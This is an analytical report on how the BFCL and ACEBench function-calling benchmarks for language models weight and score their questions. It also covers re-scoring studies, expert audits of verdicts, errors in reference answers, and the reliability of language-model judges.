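The irrelevance score appears to be an unweighted average of the non-live and live category scores, rather than the share of correct answers in the combined set of 1,124 questions. Eleven of the twelve models have scores that no whole number of correct answers in the combined set could produce, but an average of the two category scores would explain them. Because the non-live set has 240 questions and the live set has 884, this average would count one non-live question about 3.7 times as much as a live one.

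Keeping irrelevance separate from the live score solves a problem that the maintainer HuanzhiMao raised about version 2, whose overall live score included the irrelevance questions and counted every question equally. A weak model that could not format a call would get almost all the irrelevance questions right, and HuanzhiMao estimated that this would earn it at least half the total marks. Based on the published counts, the share is lower, at 875 of 2,251 questions (39%), but still generous for such a model. In version 4, irrelevance questions can contribute at most 10 points out of 100 to the overall score.

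### The overall score

With these weights, 70% of version 4's overall score comes from multi-turn tasks, web search and memory. The leaderboard results that LLM Reference copied, from an update on 12 April 2026, show how much this matters:

| Score (%) | GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 87.56 | 81.85 | 88.77 |
| Live | 80.90 | 70.39 | 82.01 |
| Irrelevance | 84.96 | 79.42 | 76.37 |
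| Multi-turn | 68.00 | 28.12 | 47.87 |
| Web search | 77.50 | 75.50 | 21.50 |
| Memory | 55.70 | 45.81 | 26.67 |
| **Overall** | **72.38** | **55.87** | **48.71** |

GLM-4.6's row confirms the weights. Its web search and memory scores average 66.60, so the agentic part contributes 26.64 points. Multi-turn tasks add 20.40, and the three single-turn scores together add 25.34. The sum is 72.38, which matches the leaderboard total.

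GLM-4.6 is 23.7 points ahead of Qwen3-32B overall, but the single-turn questions account for only 0.6 of those points. GPT-5.2 also ranks above Qwen3-32B overall, even though it scores 7 points lower on non-live calls and almost 12 points lower on live calls. Its lead in web search alone adds 10.8 points to its overall score relative to Qwen3-32B. For choosing a model to write single calls, the non-live and live scores are more useful than the overall ranking, because a model can rank higher overall and still be worse at single calls.

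The leaderboard weights its six columns unequally, so a simple average of them gives the wrong total. For Qwen3-32B, it would give 57.2 instead of 48.71. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a study of training language agents, reports all six columns and notes that its average follows the official method.

Other papers calculate their own averages. *Small agents should know what their tools do* gives no official overall score because the researchers did not run the web search or memory tests. One of its tables averages nine columns, while the "BFCL avg" in two other tables averages four. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* reports the share of correct answers on 309 single-turn questions from version 4, so Claude Opus 4.8's 84.8% in that study can't be compared with GLM-4.6's 72.38% on the leaderboard.

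Even with the official software, an incomplete run can produce misleadingly low scores. According to Gorilla's instructions, a category the tester didn't run appears as "N/A" in the detailed results but counts as zero in the summary scores. A model that answered every single-turn question correctly would score 30% overall if the tester ran nothing else. If the tester skipped only Java and JavaScript, a perfect model would score 83.3% on the non-live set.

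If only some of a category's questions are missing and the tester chooses the partial evaluation option, the software calculates the score from the questions that remain. The resulting percentage looks like any other, even if it comes from only a few questions.

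## How ACEBench is built and scored

Like BFCL, ACEBench compares function calls with reference answers, but language models wrote most of its questions. It gives more weight than BFCL does to requests the tested model cannot carry out, and checks whether the model can identify what is wrong with them.

### Gaps in earlier tests

A team from the University of Science and Technology of China, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University released the first draft in January 2025. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ACEBench*, describe four shortcomings of earlier benchmarks:

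- The conversations in BFCL and HammerBench, a test built around mobile apps, consist of text fixed in advance, so the user never reacts to what the model does.
- Few benchmarks test basic skills separately, such as filling in a list, or give the model information about a particular user.
- Many leave out faulty requests, or score them in a simplistic way.
- Some need a large language model to judge the answers, or real services to run the calls, which is expensive and can give unstable results.

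Only some of these criticisms apply to BFCL. In its comparison, the team credits BFCL with scoring that needs no language model and with testing unclear or incomplete requests, but faults it on interaction, basic skills and personal information.

ACEBench gets full marks in the same comparison, which is a little generous because most of its multi-turn questions also use fixed conversations. Only the Agent part has a user who responds, played by GPT-4o, so running the full benchmark still requires a language model besides the one under test.

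An early draft of *ACEBench* (2025) used other names for the points of comparison, such as "Imperfect" for what the team now calls "Robustness". Chen, Hao and colleagues published a version at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025 and revised the online paper the same month.

### How the team made the questions

The team had a language model generate 4,538 new functions, in Chinese and English, from the technical documents of real services. A tree of topics, which grew as the work went on, helped spread the functions across 8 domains and 68 sub-domains, including finance, health and entertainment.

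ACEBench uses synthetic functions because they stay the same, unlike the live services in ToolBench. The team modeled them on real functions to keep them realistic.

These functions may still be tidier than real ones. A language model writing a schema usually gives the function a descriptive name and explains every parameter, whereas developers contributed functions with names like `my_core_function` to BFCL's live set. Chen, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data differ from data in real applications, and that this may affect how well the scores predict performance there. But the schemas can be complex. One function for adjusting microphones takes a list of sound settings, each of which can contain its own list of effects.

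Language models also wrote the requests. One model wrote the conversation for simple questions from a template. For more complex questions, three models played the user, the assistant and the tool. The survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) classes both the functions and the requests as synthetic.

Each question comes with three to six candidate functions, according to the paper. The team usually picked them at random, which probably makes the wrong ones easy to rule out. For questions about similar functions and for multi-turn conversations, it chose related functions instead.

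The questions then went through several checks:

1. A program looked for unclear function definitions, calls that could not run, inaccurate conversations and inconsistent data.
2. Language models looked for errors in meaning and voted on the result.
3. Three language models assessed the remaining questions and flagged possible problems.
4. Two experts independently reviewed each flagged question, and a third combined their suggestions and revised it.

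The team repeated the revision process three times. An early draft reported that about 20% of questions were flagged, but the November 2025 version gives no figure.

This process could miss errors because it used the models to pick out the questions that most needed an expert's attention. If all three models passed a bad reference answer, the experts may never have examined it closely.

At least one doubtful reference answer remains in the benchmark. EvalScope's *ACEBench*, the documentation for its version of the benchmark, reproduces a question about when a total solar eclipse will next be visible from Athens "over the next five years". The reference answer searches from 1 January 2023 to 1 January 2028, but the question gives no current date, and the field that could supply one is empty. A model that starts from today's date would follow the request correctly but still fail. The question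 also has only two candidate functions, instead of three to six, and the wrong one is the microphone function.

The team has continued to correct mistakes. A copy of the project page for *ACEBench* lists changes to three reference answers on 29 October 2025, all in the category that tests basic parameter types. The same model could therefore score slightly differently on different releases, as with BFCL.

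### Normal questions

The Normal part consists of requests that the model can carry out. It has five categories, and the published percentages fit the following numbers of questions in each language:

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atom | 300 | Design a website for a technology company, choosing the industry from a fixed list |
| Single-turn | 200 | Assess a computer system, given its asset ID, a vulnerability ID and a severity level |
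| Multi-turn | 100 | Answer a question about pests in a rice crop, then one about maintaining a machine |
| Similar API | 50 | Choose between two functions for checking a baby's health |
| Preference | 50 | Update a user's notification method with the help of a profile |

Each Atom question tests one type of parameter: numbers, choices from a fixed list, lists, true-or-false values, or objects (groups of named settings). If a model does well on numbers but badly on objects, its developers know where to look for the problem. BFCL does not group its simple questions by parameter type.

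Single-turn questions may need one call or several, so this category combines what BFCL would call multiple and parallel multiple questions. In multi-turn questions, the user either changes the subject, as in the rice example, or refines an earlier request. The model has to take the right values from the conversation. EvalScope counts a multi-turn conversation as correct only if every step is correct, and describes this as the official method.

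The baby example shows how hard the "similar API" category can be, for the authors as well as the model. A parent says a vein has been visible on their baby's nose for five days, and the baby is crying and has a poor appetite. One function checks common reasons for a persistent vein and suggests actions. The other assesses the vein and related symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor. The second seems to fit better, but the first is not clearly wrong.

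For preference questions, the prompt includes a profile with details such as the user's email address, home city and past orders. The model has to pick out the relevant details and put them into the call. In the notification example, the profile includes the user's choice to receive promotional deals by phone.

ACEBench scores Normal questions by AST matching, with no partial credit. Some questions have several acceptable answers, and the model passes if its answer matches any of them.

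The standard prompt limits the number of acceptable answers by instructing the model to include optional parameters only if the user mentions them, and to copy the user's wording unless the schema specifies a format. The copying rule could at least have settled whether to add the country to "Ha Noi" in BFCL's weather question. It does not help when the function needs something the user did not write, such as the latitude and longitude of Athens.

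ACEBench's standard prompt presents the functions as text and requires calls in a particular bracketed format, so the original test uses prompt mode. EvalScope has documented two versions, one of which uses the standard prompt and gives zero for any output it cannot parse. The other also passes the functions through the tool-calling interface. An ACEBench score from EvalScope may depend on which version the tester used.

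### Special questions

Every request in the Special part has a problem that prevents the model from making a correct call. The model has to identify the problem and report it in a set form:

| Problem | Request | Reply that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | List cities in the Middle East by internet speed, with no mention of ascending or descending order, which the function requires | "Missing necessary parameters (sort) for the api (Get_Middle_East_Cities)" |
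| Wrongly formatted parameter | Get details of the tennis team "Team@1234", when names may contain only letters and spaces | "There is incorrect value (Team@1234) for the parameters (team_name)", followed by a few fixed words |
| Irrelevant request | Find restaurants in New York, using functions for weather reports and travel destinations | "Due to the limitations of the function, I cannot solve this problem." |

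Each kind appears to have 50 questions in each language. The team made the irrelevant requests by removing the correct function from Normal questions.

In its single-turn irrelevance questions, BFCL accepts any reply without a readable call, whereas ACEBench requires the model to report the right kind of problem and, for the first two kinds, name the parameter. Models fine-tuned for function calling do especially badly on this part of ACEBench. ACEBench can also test missing information in a single turn, because it scores the model's report of the problem without needing a reply from the user.

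EvalScope describes the scoring as a comparison with fixed diagnostic text, so a helpful reply can fail. If a model answered the tennis request with "Could you check the team's name? It can't contain symbols or numbers", most users would know what to do, but the reply would probably get no marks.

ACEBench requires fixed wording because the team wanted to avoid the cost and instability of using a language model to judge whether a free-form reply identified the problem. A program can check for a fixed sentence at little cost and get the same result every time. The prompt contains the templates, so a model that ignores them has failed to follow an instruction, but following instructions is a different ability from noticing a missing parameter.

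Chen, Hao and colleagues provide some evidence on how often the wording matters. They divided failures into those where the model did not detect the problem and those where it detected a problem but reported it unclearly or incorrectly. The totals match the 200 questions about missing and wrongly formatted parameters in the two languages combined:

| Model | Did not detect the problem | Reported it badly |
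|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 130 | 36 |
| Phi-3-mini | 143 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 145 | 6 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 188 | 4 |

Bad reports account for 22% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures and only 2% of Watt-Tool-8B's, which suggests that most failures are not just a matter of wording. But that inference depends on how the team classified replies that asked a sensible question in the model's own words. If the team looked only for the fixed sentences, it would have counted those replies as failures to detect the problem. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models, which are the most likely to notice a problem and ask about it naturally.

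Some of the problems are debatable too. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for cities sorted by internet speed, and the model fails because it chose descending order when the user had not specified an order. The user probably wants the fastest first, so in an application that choice might be better than a follow-up question. The case for asking is much clearer in another of the team's examples, a flight booking with no departure city.

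The Special part also does not test whether a model asks too often. All its requests are faulty, so a model gains nothing by making a call. In the Normal part, a call is always right, and a different prompt permits only calls. A model therefore gets a strong hint about which kind of reply to give, and neither part measures how well it would choose if the requests were mixed. A model that answered every Special question with the sentence for irrelevant requests would score 33%.

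### Agent tasks

For the Agent part, experts wrote tasks for simulated services, such as a phone and a food-delivery platform, that change as the model makes calls. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 tasks, with 30 in which a simulated user keeps taking part and 20 in which the user speaks only once. A task counts toward end-to-end accuracy only if the final state is exactly right. Process accuracy gives credit for each expected step, so completing three steps out of four scores 75%. In one run shown in *FAMA*, Qwen2.5-72B had to send a message to Frank. It turned on the Wi-Fi and deleted an old message to make room, but never corrected the sender's name, so the message did not go through and the task failed. A single-turn test would have stopped after the first attempt to send. The main Agent score is based on the final state and counts toward the overall ACEBench score,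 so the overall score does not measure single calls alone.

### The overall score

ACEBench weights each part by the square root of its number of questions:

weight of a part = √(questions in that part) ÷ sum of the three square roots

EvalScope gives the weights as 0.578 for Normal, 0.2676 for Special and 0.1545 for Agent. They fit 700, 150 and 50 questions:

| Part | Questions per language | Square root | ACEBench weight | Weight by size | GPT-4o's score (%) |
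|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 700 | 26.5 | 0.578 | 0.778 | 87.6 |
| Special | 150 | 12.2 | 0.268 | 0.167 | 93.0 |
| Agent | 50 | 7.1 | 0.154 | 0.056 | 63.8 |

GPT-4o gets 50.6 points from the Normal part, 24.9 from Special and 9.9 from Agent, for a total of 85.4. Its total would be 87.2 if each question counted equally and 81.5 if each part did. Weighting each part by the square root of its size is a compromise between these two methods. One Agent task counts about 3.7 times as much as one Normal question, and one Special question about 2.2 times as much.

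The difference is small for GPT-4o, but the formula can change how models compare. Qwen-Max, an Alibaba model, scored 78.4 overall and DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.8. Weighting by size would put both at 81.4, because DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better on Normal questions and much worse on Agent tasks. Watt-Tool-8B scored lower than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 45.7 to 48.9, but weighting by size would put it ahead, 60.0 to 59.1.

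The entry counts used to calculate the weights do not quite match the published data. The paper gives a total of 2,000 entries, while EvalScope has 1,023 in English and 1,017 in Chinese. EvalScope's English version has 823 Normal entries, while the formula uses 700. The extra 123 may come from storing each step of a multi-turn conversation as a separate entry. Using 823 would raise GPT-4o's total score by only about 0.1 points.

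An incomplete ACEBench run in EvalScope can make a model look better, because EvalScope recalculates the weights when a tester leaves out a part. GPT-4o's total, for example, would rise from 85.4 to 89.3 without the Agent tasks. BFCL's software instead counts missing categories as zero, which lowers the model's score.

### The original results

Chen, Hao and colleagues tested models that were current in late 2024 and early 2025. These are some of their results for the two languages combined:

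| Model | Normal (%) | Special (%) | Agent (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 93.0 | 63.8 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 88.0 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.1 | 80.7 | 60.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen-Max | 84.2 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.5 | 73.0 | 34.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9 | 77.4 | 39.5 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 | 47.0 | 13.8 | 54.8 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 75.6 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 45.7 |

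Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how well the benchmark could tell models apart. Scores differed much more between models on the Agent and Special parts than on the Normal part. Within the Normal part, GPT-4o scored highest on atom questions (93.4%) and lowest on multi-turn ones (77.0%).

Wrong parameter values were the most common error on Normal questions, and wrong output format came second. In one value error, a user gives a device ID as GPS-7524 and then corrects it to GPS-7526, but the model uses the first ID. In one format error, the model writes the right values but puts "user" in place of the function name. Other models give a system ID as text instead of a number, or choose a function that recommends fonts for a question about symmetry in an Escher print.

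Because models make many format errors, a Normal score partly measures how well a model follows ACEBench's bracketed format. This may help explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, which got 79.9% on Normal questions. *MCPVerse* found that a later Claude model did far worse in prompt mode than in native mode, but the ACEBench results do not include a native-mode run, which would show whether the format lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

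Of the 21 models, 18 scored higher overall in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o scored 89.6 in Chinese and 81.1 in English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.6 and 62.2. It seems unlikely that both are so much better at Chinese, so the English questions may be less clear, or their reference answers may contain more mistakes.

The English and Chinese results are also easy to confuse. The leaderboard on the project page, which a copy of *ACEBench* on GitHub reproduces, gives GPT-4o 89.6 and has no language label, but its figures match the Chinese results in the paper. Someone who compared a new model's English score with this leaderboard would underestimate the new model by several points.

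### Scores since then

Later papers often use only part of ACEBench. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), a study of training models to reason about tool use, includes only atom and single-turn questions. *ToolLoop* (2026), which tests a way of generating training data, reports scores for four of the five Normal categories. LLM Stats' *ACEBench* page, which collects published results, lists only two models, both versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) reports an overall score for HEART, a system that adds planning and checking around a language model.

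| Source | Model or system | Score (%) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Stats | Kimi K2 Instruct | 76.5 | overall score |
| *ToolLoop* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 64.9 | average of four Normal categories |
| *ToolLoop* | ToolLoop-4B | 72.1 | average of four Normal categories |
| *Harness Engineering* | HEART | 86.9 | overall score |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 23.3 | 30 Agent tasks, end-to-end |

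These numbers cannot form a single ranking. *ToolLoop* leaves the Special and Agent parts out of the average it labels "Overall", so Qwen3-4B's 64.9 is not comparable with the 54.8 that the older Qwen2.5-7B got in the original results. On the four categories that *ToolLoop* averages, Qwen2.5-7B would score 68.8 for both languages combined, or 61.8 for English alone.

Chen, Hao and colleagues tested Kimi K2 only in English. If Moonshot AI's figure is also for English, it should be compared with GPT-4o's English score of 81.1 rather than 85.4, which would put Kimi K2 about 5 points behind GPT-4o instead of 9.

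HEART's paper compares the system's score of 86.9 with 79.6 for the best open-source model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. But the baseline scores are the same as those in the original ACEBench paper, so this compares a 2026 system with models from more than a year earlier. GPT-4o had already scored 85.4 without any added system. HEART's clearest gains over Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were on multi-turn questions (83.5% against 71.0%) and Agent tasks (72.3% against 60.8%), which are weak evidence of how well it writes a single call.

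## Re-scoring and human review: how often the scorer is wrong

A scorer can mark a correct call wrong (a false negative) or a wrong call right (a false positive). Researchers have looked for both errors by scoring the same calls under different rules and asking people to check the verdicts. The best evidence on BFCL's single-turn questions suggests that nearly one in five of one model's failures may be false negatives. A separate audit found that experts disagreed with BFCL on 20% of tasks, but those were almost certainly multi-turn tasks. There seems to be no similar check of ACEBench.

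### Scoring the same calls twice

Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran GPT-5.3-chat on 2,351 single-turn BFCL questions, then scored its calls with both BFCL's scorer and their own more tolerant one. The total equals BFCL's 2,501 call questions minus the 150 about Java and JavaScript, so they probably left those out.

The scores were 84.13% with BFCL's scorer and 86.73% with the tolerant one, which correspond to these counts:

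| | Tolerant scorer accepts | Tolerant scorer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL's scorer accepts | 1,972 | 6 |
| BFCL's scorer rejects | 67 | 306 |

BFCL's scorer rejected 373 calls, and the tolerant scorer accepted 67 of them (18%). The tolerant scorer rejected only 6 of the 1,978 calls that BFCL's scorer accepted. If the tolerant scorer is right in these cases, BFCL's scorer wrongly rejects calls far more often than it wrongly accepts them.

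The 2.6-point difference matters more as models improve, because false negatives make up a larger share of their failures. If a better model made half as many real mistakes, about 153 instead of 306, and the scorer still rejected 67 of its correct calls, those 67 calls would be 30% of its failures.

False negatives affect a ranking only if some models have more of them than others. If every model writes a date in the same rejected form, they all lose the same marks. Agarwal and colleagues published this comparison for only one model, so it does not show whether better scoring would change the leaderboard's order.

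Because both scorers worked on identical calls, the difference must come from the scoring rules. Re-running a benchmark in different software cannot isolate the effect of those rules. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran BFCL with their own prompts and way of handling calls. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 69.7% on non-live questions, below the published 85.8%, but 80.6% on live questions, above the published 77.9%. Some of the calls probably changed, so these gaps provide little evidence about scoring mistakes.

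### Which faults affect BFCL's own questions

Agarwal and colleagues give examples of correct calls that BFCL's scorer rejected:

| Fault | Model's call | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| List order | keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" | the same keywords in the opposite order |
| Omitted default | `limit=50` | `limit=50, page=0`, where the description gives 0 as the default page |
| Time format | `1990-05-15T00:00:00` | the same time with a final Z, which stands for UTC |
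| Date wording | "15 June" | "15th June" |
| Nested object | login details for two services | exactly the same details |
| List of lists | three lists of numbers | exactly the same lists |
| List of objects | a student's courses and grades | the same courses and grades in a different order |

They took these examples from five datasets and did not report how many of the 67 BFCL calls each fault affected. BFCL's rules and data format still show which faults are possible.

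Differences in list order or date format can cause false negatives on BFCL's own questions. Even after the scorer cleans up the text, "15june" doesn't match "15thjune", and a timestamp with a final Z doesn't match the same timestamp without it. In these cases, a model's answer is marked correct only if the reference answer lists the form the model used.

Omitted defaults should cause fewer problems in BFCL because its reference answers can mark a parameter as optional. The `page` example would fail only if the author forgot to mark `page` as optional. Datasets from elsewhere usually have no such marks. If they were converted to BFCL's format, the scorer would require every parameter in the reference answer, including those a caller could safely omit.

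Conversion alone causes the nested-object fault. The login example uses the label "object", which BFCL's scorer cannot process, so even an exact copy of the reference answer fails.

Conversion probably explains the list-of-lists fault too. BFCL keeps the accepted answers in a list, so a single answer made up of three lists needs an extra pair of brackets around it. If a converted dataset lacks those brackets, the scorer treats the three lists as alternative answers and rejects a call that contains all of them.

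These faults matter much more on other datasets, as GPT-5.3-chat's scores show:

| Dataset | Entries | BFCL's scorer (%) | Tolerant scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13 | 86.73 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73 | 86.49 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99 | 88.46 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35 | 82.32 |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00 | 53.16 |

BFCL's scorer rejected every call on ConFETTI, a set of conversations between people and assistants. Across all five datasets, the model scored 35.08% with BFCL's scorer and 85.84% with the tolerant one. But BFCL questions make up only 1.5% of the entries in these datasets, so we can infer almost nothing about the leaderboard from the 51-point gap. Agarwal and colleagues say that BFCL's scorer works well on its own benchmark. Developers who want to use the scorer on their own functions should first check the type labels, optional parameters and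 lists in their converted data.

### Whether the tolerant scorer accepts wrong calls

The 18% estimate assumes that all 67 extra calls are correct. Some may not be, because each way of relaxing the rules can let incorrect calls pass.

A scorer that ignores list order can accept swapped coordinates. Agarwal and colleagues know that order sometimes matters, because they list swapped coordinates among the mistakes they corrected in ConFETTI's reference answers.

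The riskiest change is probably the one for longer text. If the reference answer contains several words and the model's wording differs, the tolerant scorer compares the two using DistilBERT, a small language model, and accepts a similarity of at least 0.85 out of 1. This can allow a harmless paraphrase, but texts that share most of their words can have different meanings. The scorer might well treat "flight from Paris to London" and "flight from London to Paris" as equivalent.

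Agarwal and colleagues also accept "CHI" for Chicago in a sales-tax request. A person would understand the abbreviation, but a tax function that looks up cities by name might not find a match.

When they prepared training data for their model-choosing program, they counted a call as correct if its match score was at least 0.75. BFCL's scorer gives no partial credit for single-turn calls, although they describe 0.75 as BFCL's own threshold. If they used the same cut-off to compare the scorers, some of the 67 calls could contain a wrong value.

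The team checked its scorer with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a GPT-4o judge, but published no error rate. The judge's support is weak evidence, because the team had rejected using a language model to label calls after finding that it often approved subtly wrong values. Human review of all 67 disputed calls would be a better test and would take about 11 hours at ten minutes each.

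The true number of false negatives could also be higher than 67. Both scorers use the same reference answers, so a correct call can fail under both if the reference answer is wrong or leaves out a reasonable alternative.

Human review cannot show how often the scorer is wrong if the reviewers have no way to overrule it. In *Gecko* (2026), a study of simulated tools, people examined GPT-4o's failures on BFCL's live simple questions. They labelled each failure as either a schema violation or an unsuitable value, such as one with the wrong level of detail. Neither label covers a correct call that the scorer rejected, so a reviewer who saw "Hanoi" where the reference answer required "Ha Noi, Vietnam" could only have recorded a model error.

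### The 20% disagreement with experts

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues at CoreThink AI and Stanford University audited four benchmarks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026). Three experts examined records of what a model did in 496 tasks and disagreed with 92 of the benchmarks' verdicts (18.5%). For BFCL version 4, they disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts, all on answers from one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

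The audit does not specify which BFCL categories the 200 tasks came from, but several details suggest they came from the multi-turn part. Its only published breakdown covers 50 tasks from the basic multi-turn category. The model failed 25 of them, 20 because the simulated services ended in the wrong state and 5 because it made no call in a turn that required one. AST matching does not produce wrong-state failures, because it runs no calls and has no state to compare.

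The number of tasks fits too. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes BFCL's multi-turn part as four categories of 200 tasks each, so the audit's sample is the same size as one category. In a companion paper, *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used only the basic multi-turn category from BFCL.

The 20% therefore should not be applied to single-turn scores. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the code for multi-turn scoring. That code runs the model's calls and the reference calls in separate copies of the simulated services, then compares the services' states after each user turn. It also checks that the results of the reference calls appear among the model's results. A mistake in this process does not show whether AST matching would accept a single weather call.

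Most of the causes listed in the audit are also specific to multi-turn tasks. They include irrelevant differences in state, comparing a whole record when only part of it matters, and stopping before the model can correct an earlier mistake. Differences in punctuation, also on the list, could affect single-turn questions, but the AST scorer ignores most punctuation in text.

Even for multi-turn tasks, the 20% is hard to interpret because Vaghasiya and colleagues do not say how many of the 40 disagreements were false negatives and how many were false positives. If there were 20 of each, the model's total score would be right even though 40 individual verdicts were wrong.

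The authors also have an interest in the result, because they offer a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas. They report that its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). But they tested it with different tasks and models, and they acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison with BFCL.

### A second paper with the same 89 hours

The audit reports that reviewing the 496 tasks took 89 annotator-hours, or about 10.8 minutes per task. *Forethought* also reports that three experts spent about 89 annotator-hours, but on a different amount of work. According to Bhat and colleagues, the experts reviewed the failures of every system in the paper on each benchmark.

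Those systems failed about 1,740 BFCL version 4 conversations in total, judging by their scores on 200 conversations each. Reviewing them all in 89 hours would have allowed about three minutes per conversation and left no time for the other benchmarks. The two papers may describe the same review, or one may report the time wrongly. They should not be treated as two independent checks of BFCL.

*Forethought* introduces a system of the same name that adds planning and checks around a language model. The human review raised the BFCL scores of all systems, but it helped the authors' own system most:

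| Model | Rise when used alone (points) | Rise with Forethought (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 18.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.5 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17.5 | 18.5 |

On average, the review added 19.7 points with Forethought and 11.4 without it. BFCL's scoring may be less fair to Forethought, for example because the system takes extra steps. The reviewers may also have been more generous to it. Bhat and colleagues do not claim that the reviewers were independent of the system's developers, and nobody has independently checked the new labels. Because the review raised every system's scores and changed the ranking of a few pairs of systems, Bhat and colleagues treat the original automatic scores as their main results.

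Since the experts reviewed only failures, their corrections could only raise scores. They would not have found any wrong answers that BFCL had accepted.

At least one explanation in *Forethought* is doubtful. In one example, the system checks whether the user is logged in before posting a tweet, and *Forethought* attributes the failure to this extra check. But Kovalenko and Redchych found that BFCL does not penalise extra calls that leave the final state unchanged. The system probably failed for some other reason, such as the tweet's exact wording.

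### Mistakes in the reference answers

A scorer that applies its rules correctly can still give the wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. It then fails a correct call and passes one that makes the same mistake as the reference answer.

BFCL's team has repeatedly found such problems, according to its release notes. SourceForge's copy of some early notes lists two fixes to answers for parallel and parallel multiple questions. Later notes, also on SourceForge, list a fix to the questions and answers in version 2, and the July 2025 notes list corrections to six live questions. These notes don't give an error rate, because the titles of the earlier changes don't include the number of questions corrected, and nobody has published a full review of the remaining answers.

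ACEBench has a shorter public record of corrections. Its project page lists corrections to three reference answers in October 2025. The list could be short because the answers are better or because fewer people have checked them.

Liu and Han published a list of 31 faulty items in BFCL's multi-turn part that they had verified by hand. If these are the only faulty ones among the 800 multi-turn tasks, the error rate is 3.9%. The rate for single-turn questions could be higher or lower, since they have different answers and a different scorer.

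Agarwal and colleagues reviewed ConFETTI, which contains 506 entries from 109 conversations that people wrote by simulating users and assistants. They had GPT-5 check each entry and suggest corrections, which a human reviewer accepted, declined or edited. The review led to corrections in 138 entries, or 27%.

Fewer than 27% had a wrong reference answer, however. The team corrected 71 answers (14%) and clarified 86 conversations (17%), with 19 entries receiving both kinds of change. These are some of the mistakes in the answers:

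| User's request | Original reference answer |
|---|---|
| Find out what an insurance policy covers | Gets general information about the policy |
| Check the balance of a savings account | Uses the number of the checking account |
| Book an appointment for 4:20 p.m. Eastern time | Books it for 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20 UTC |
| Send a reply about a "white elephant" gift exchange | Uses "Secret Santa" in the subject line |

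Among the error types with a published count, wrong parameter values were the most common, with 21 corrections. Another 14 answers used the wrong function. A model would have lost a mark for handling the savings account correctly and passed if it confused the two accounts.

All but one of the 86 clarifications dealt with missing dates. In one, a user asked to fly on 25 December without giving a year, but the reference answer required 2023, so the team added the year to the request. ACEBench's question about a solar eclipse in Athens has the same problem. Newer models may do worse on such questions simply because they assume a later year.

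ConFETTI's 14% is not a good estimate for BFCL or ACEBench. Many of ConFETTI's answers depend on earlier parts of a conversation, so whoever writes them has more chances to use the wrong account or skip a step. BFCL's single-turn questions are simpler in this respect, but users have been reporting mistakes in them since 2024.

The ConFETTI review could have missed errors because no person looked at the entries that GPT-5 had judged correct. ACEBench's checks have a similar weakness.

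### Language models as judges

A language model could replace the fixed scorer or check its rejections. It might treat "15 June" and "15th June" as the same date, or accept "Hanoi" as a suitable location for a weather request, without a list of every acceptable answer. It could also accept a sensible reply to one of ACEBench's faulty requests, even if the reply did not use the required sentence.

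The same tolerance can hide real mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tried a strong language model as a judge and found that it was expensive and inconsistent, and that it often accepted calls with subtly wrong values. They give no error rate. These mistakes are serious in function calling because one wrong digit can change an account number or the size of a share order.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely six judges agreed with a rule-based scorer on 3,808 multi-step tasks in a format similar to BFCL's. On hard requests with no reference answer, agreement depended more on which model made the calls than on which judge marked them. Agreement was 69% to 73% on calls from SmolLM3-3B, a small model, and 83% to 85% on calls from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

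The judges' instructions set full marks as the default, which was part of the problem. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B but only 0.4 points for Llama-3.3-70B. The original instructions had therefore inflated the small model's scores. On a leaderboard, such inflation would make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

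Giving the judge a reference answer did not always help. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement on hard requests was 84.6% without a reference answer and 78.9% with one, whether the reference came from the right task or a different one. Verma and colleagues suggest that the model relied too heavily on whatever reference it received. But if so, it should have done worse with the wrong answer than with the right one. Gemini may have become stricter because it had a reference at all, or because the prompt was different.

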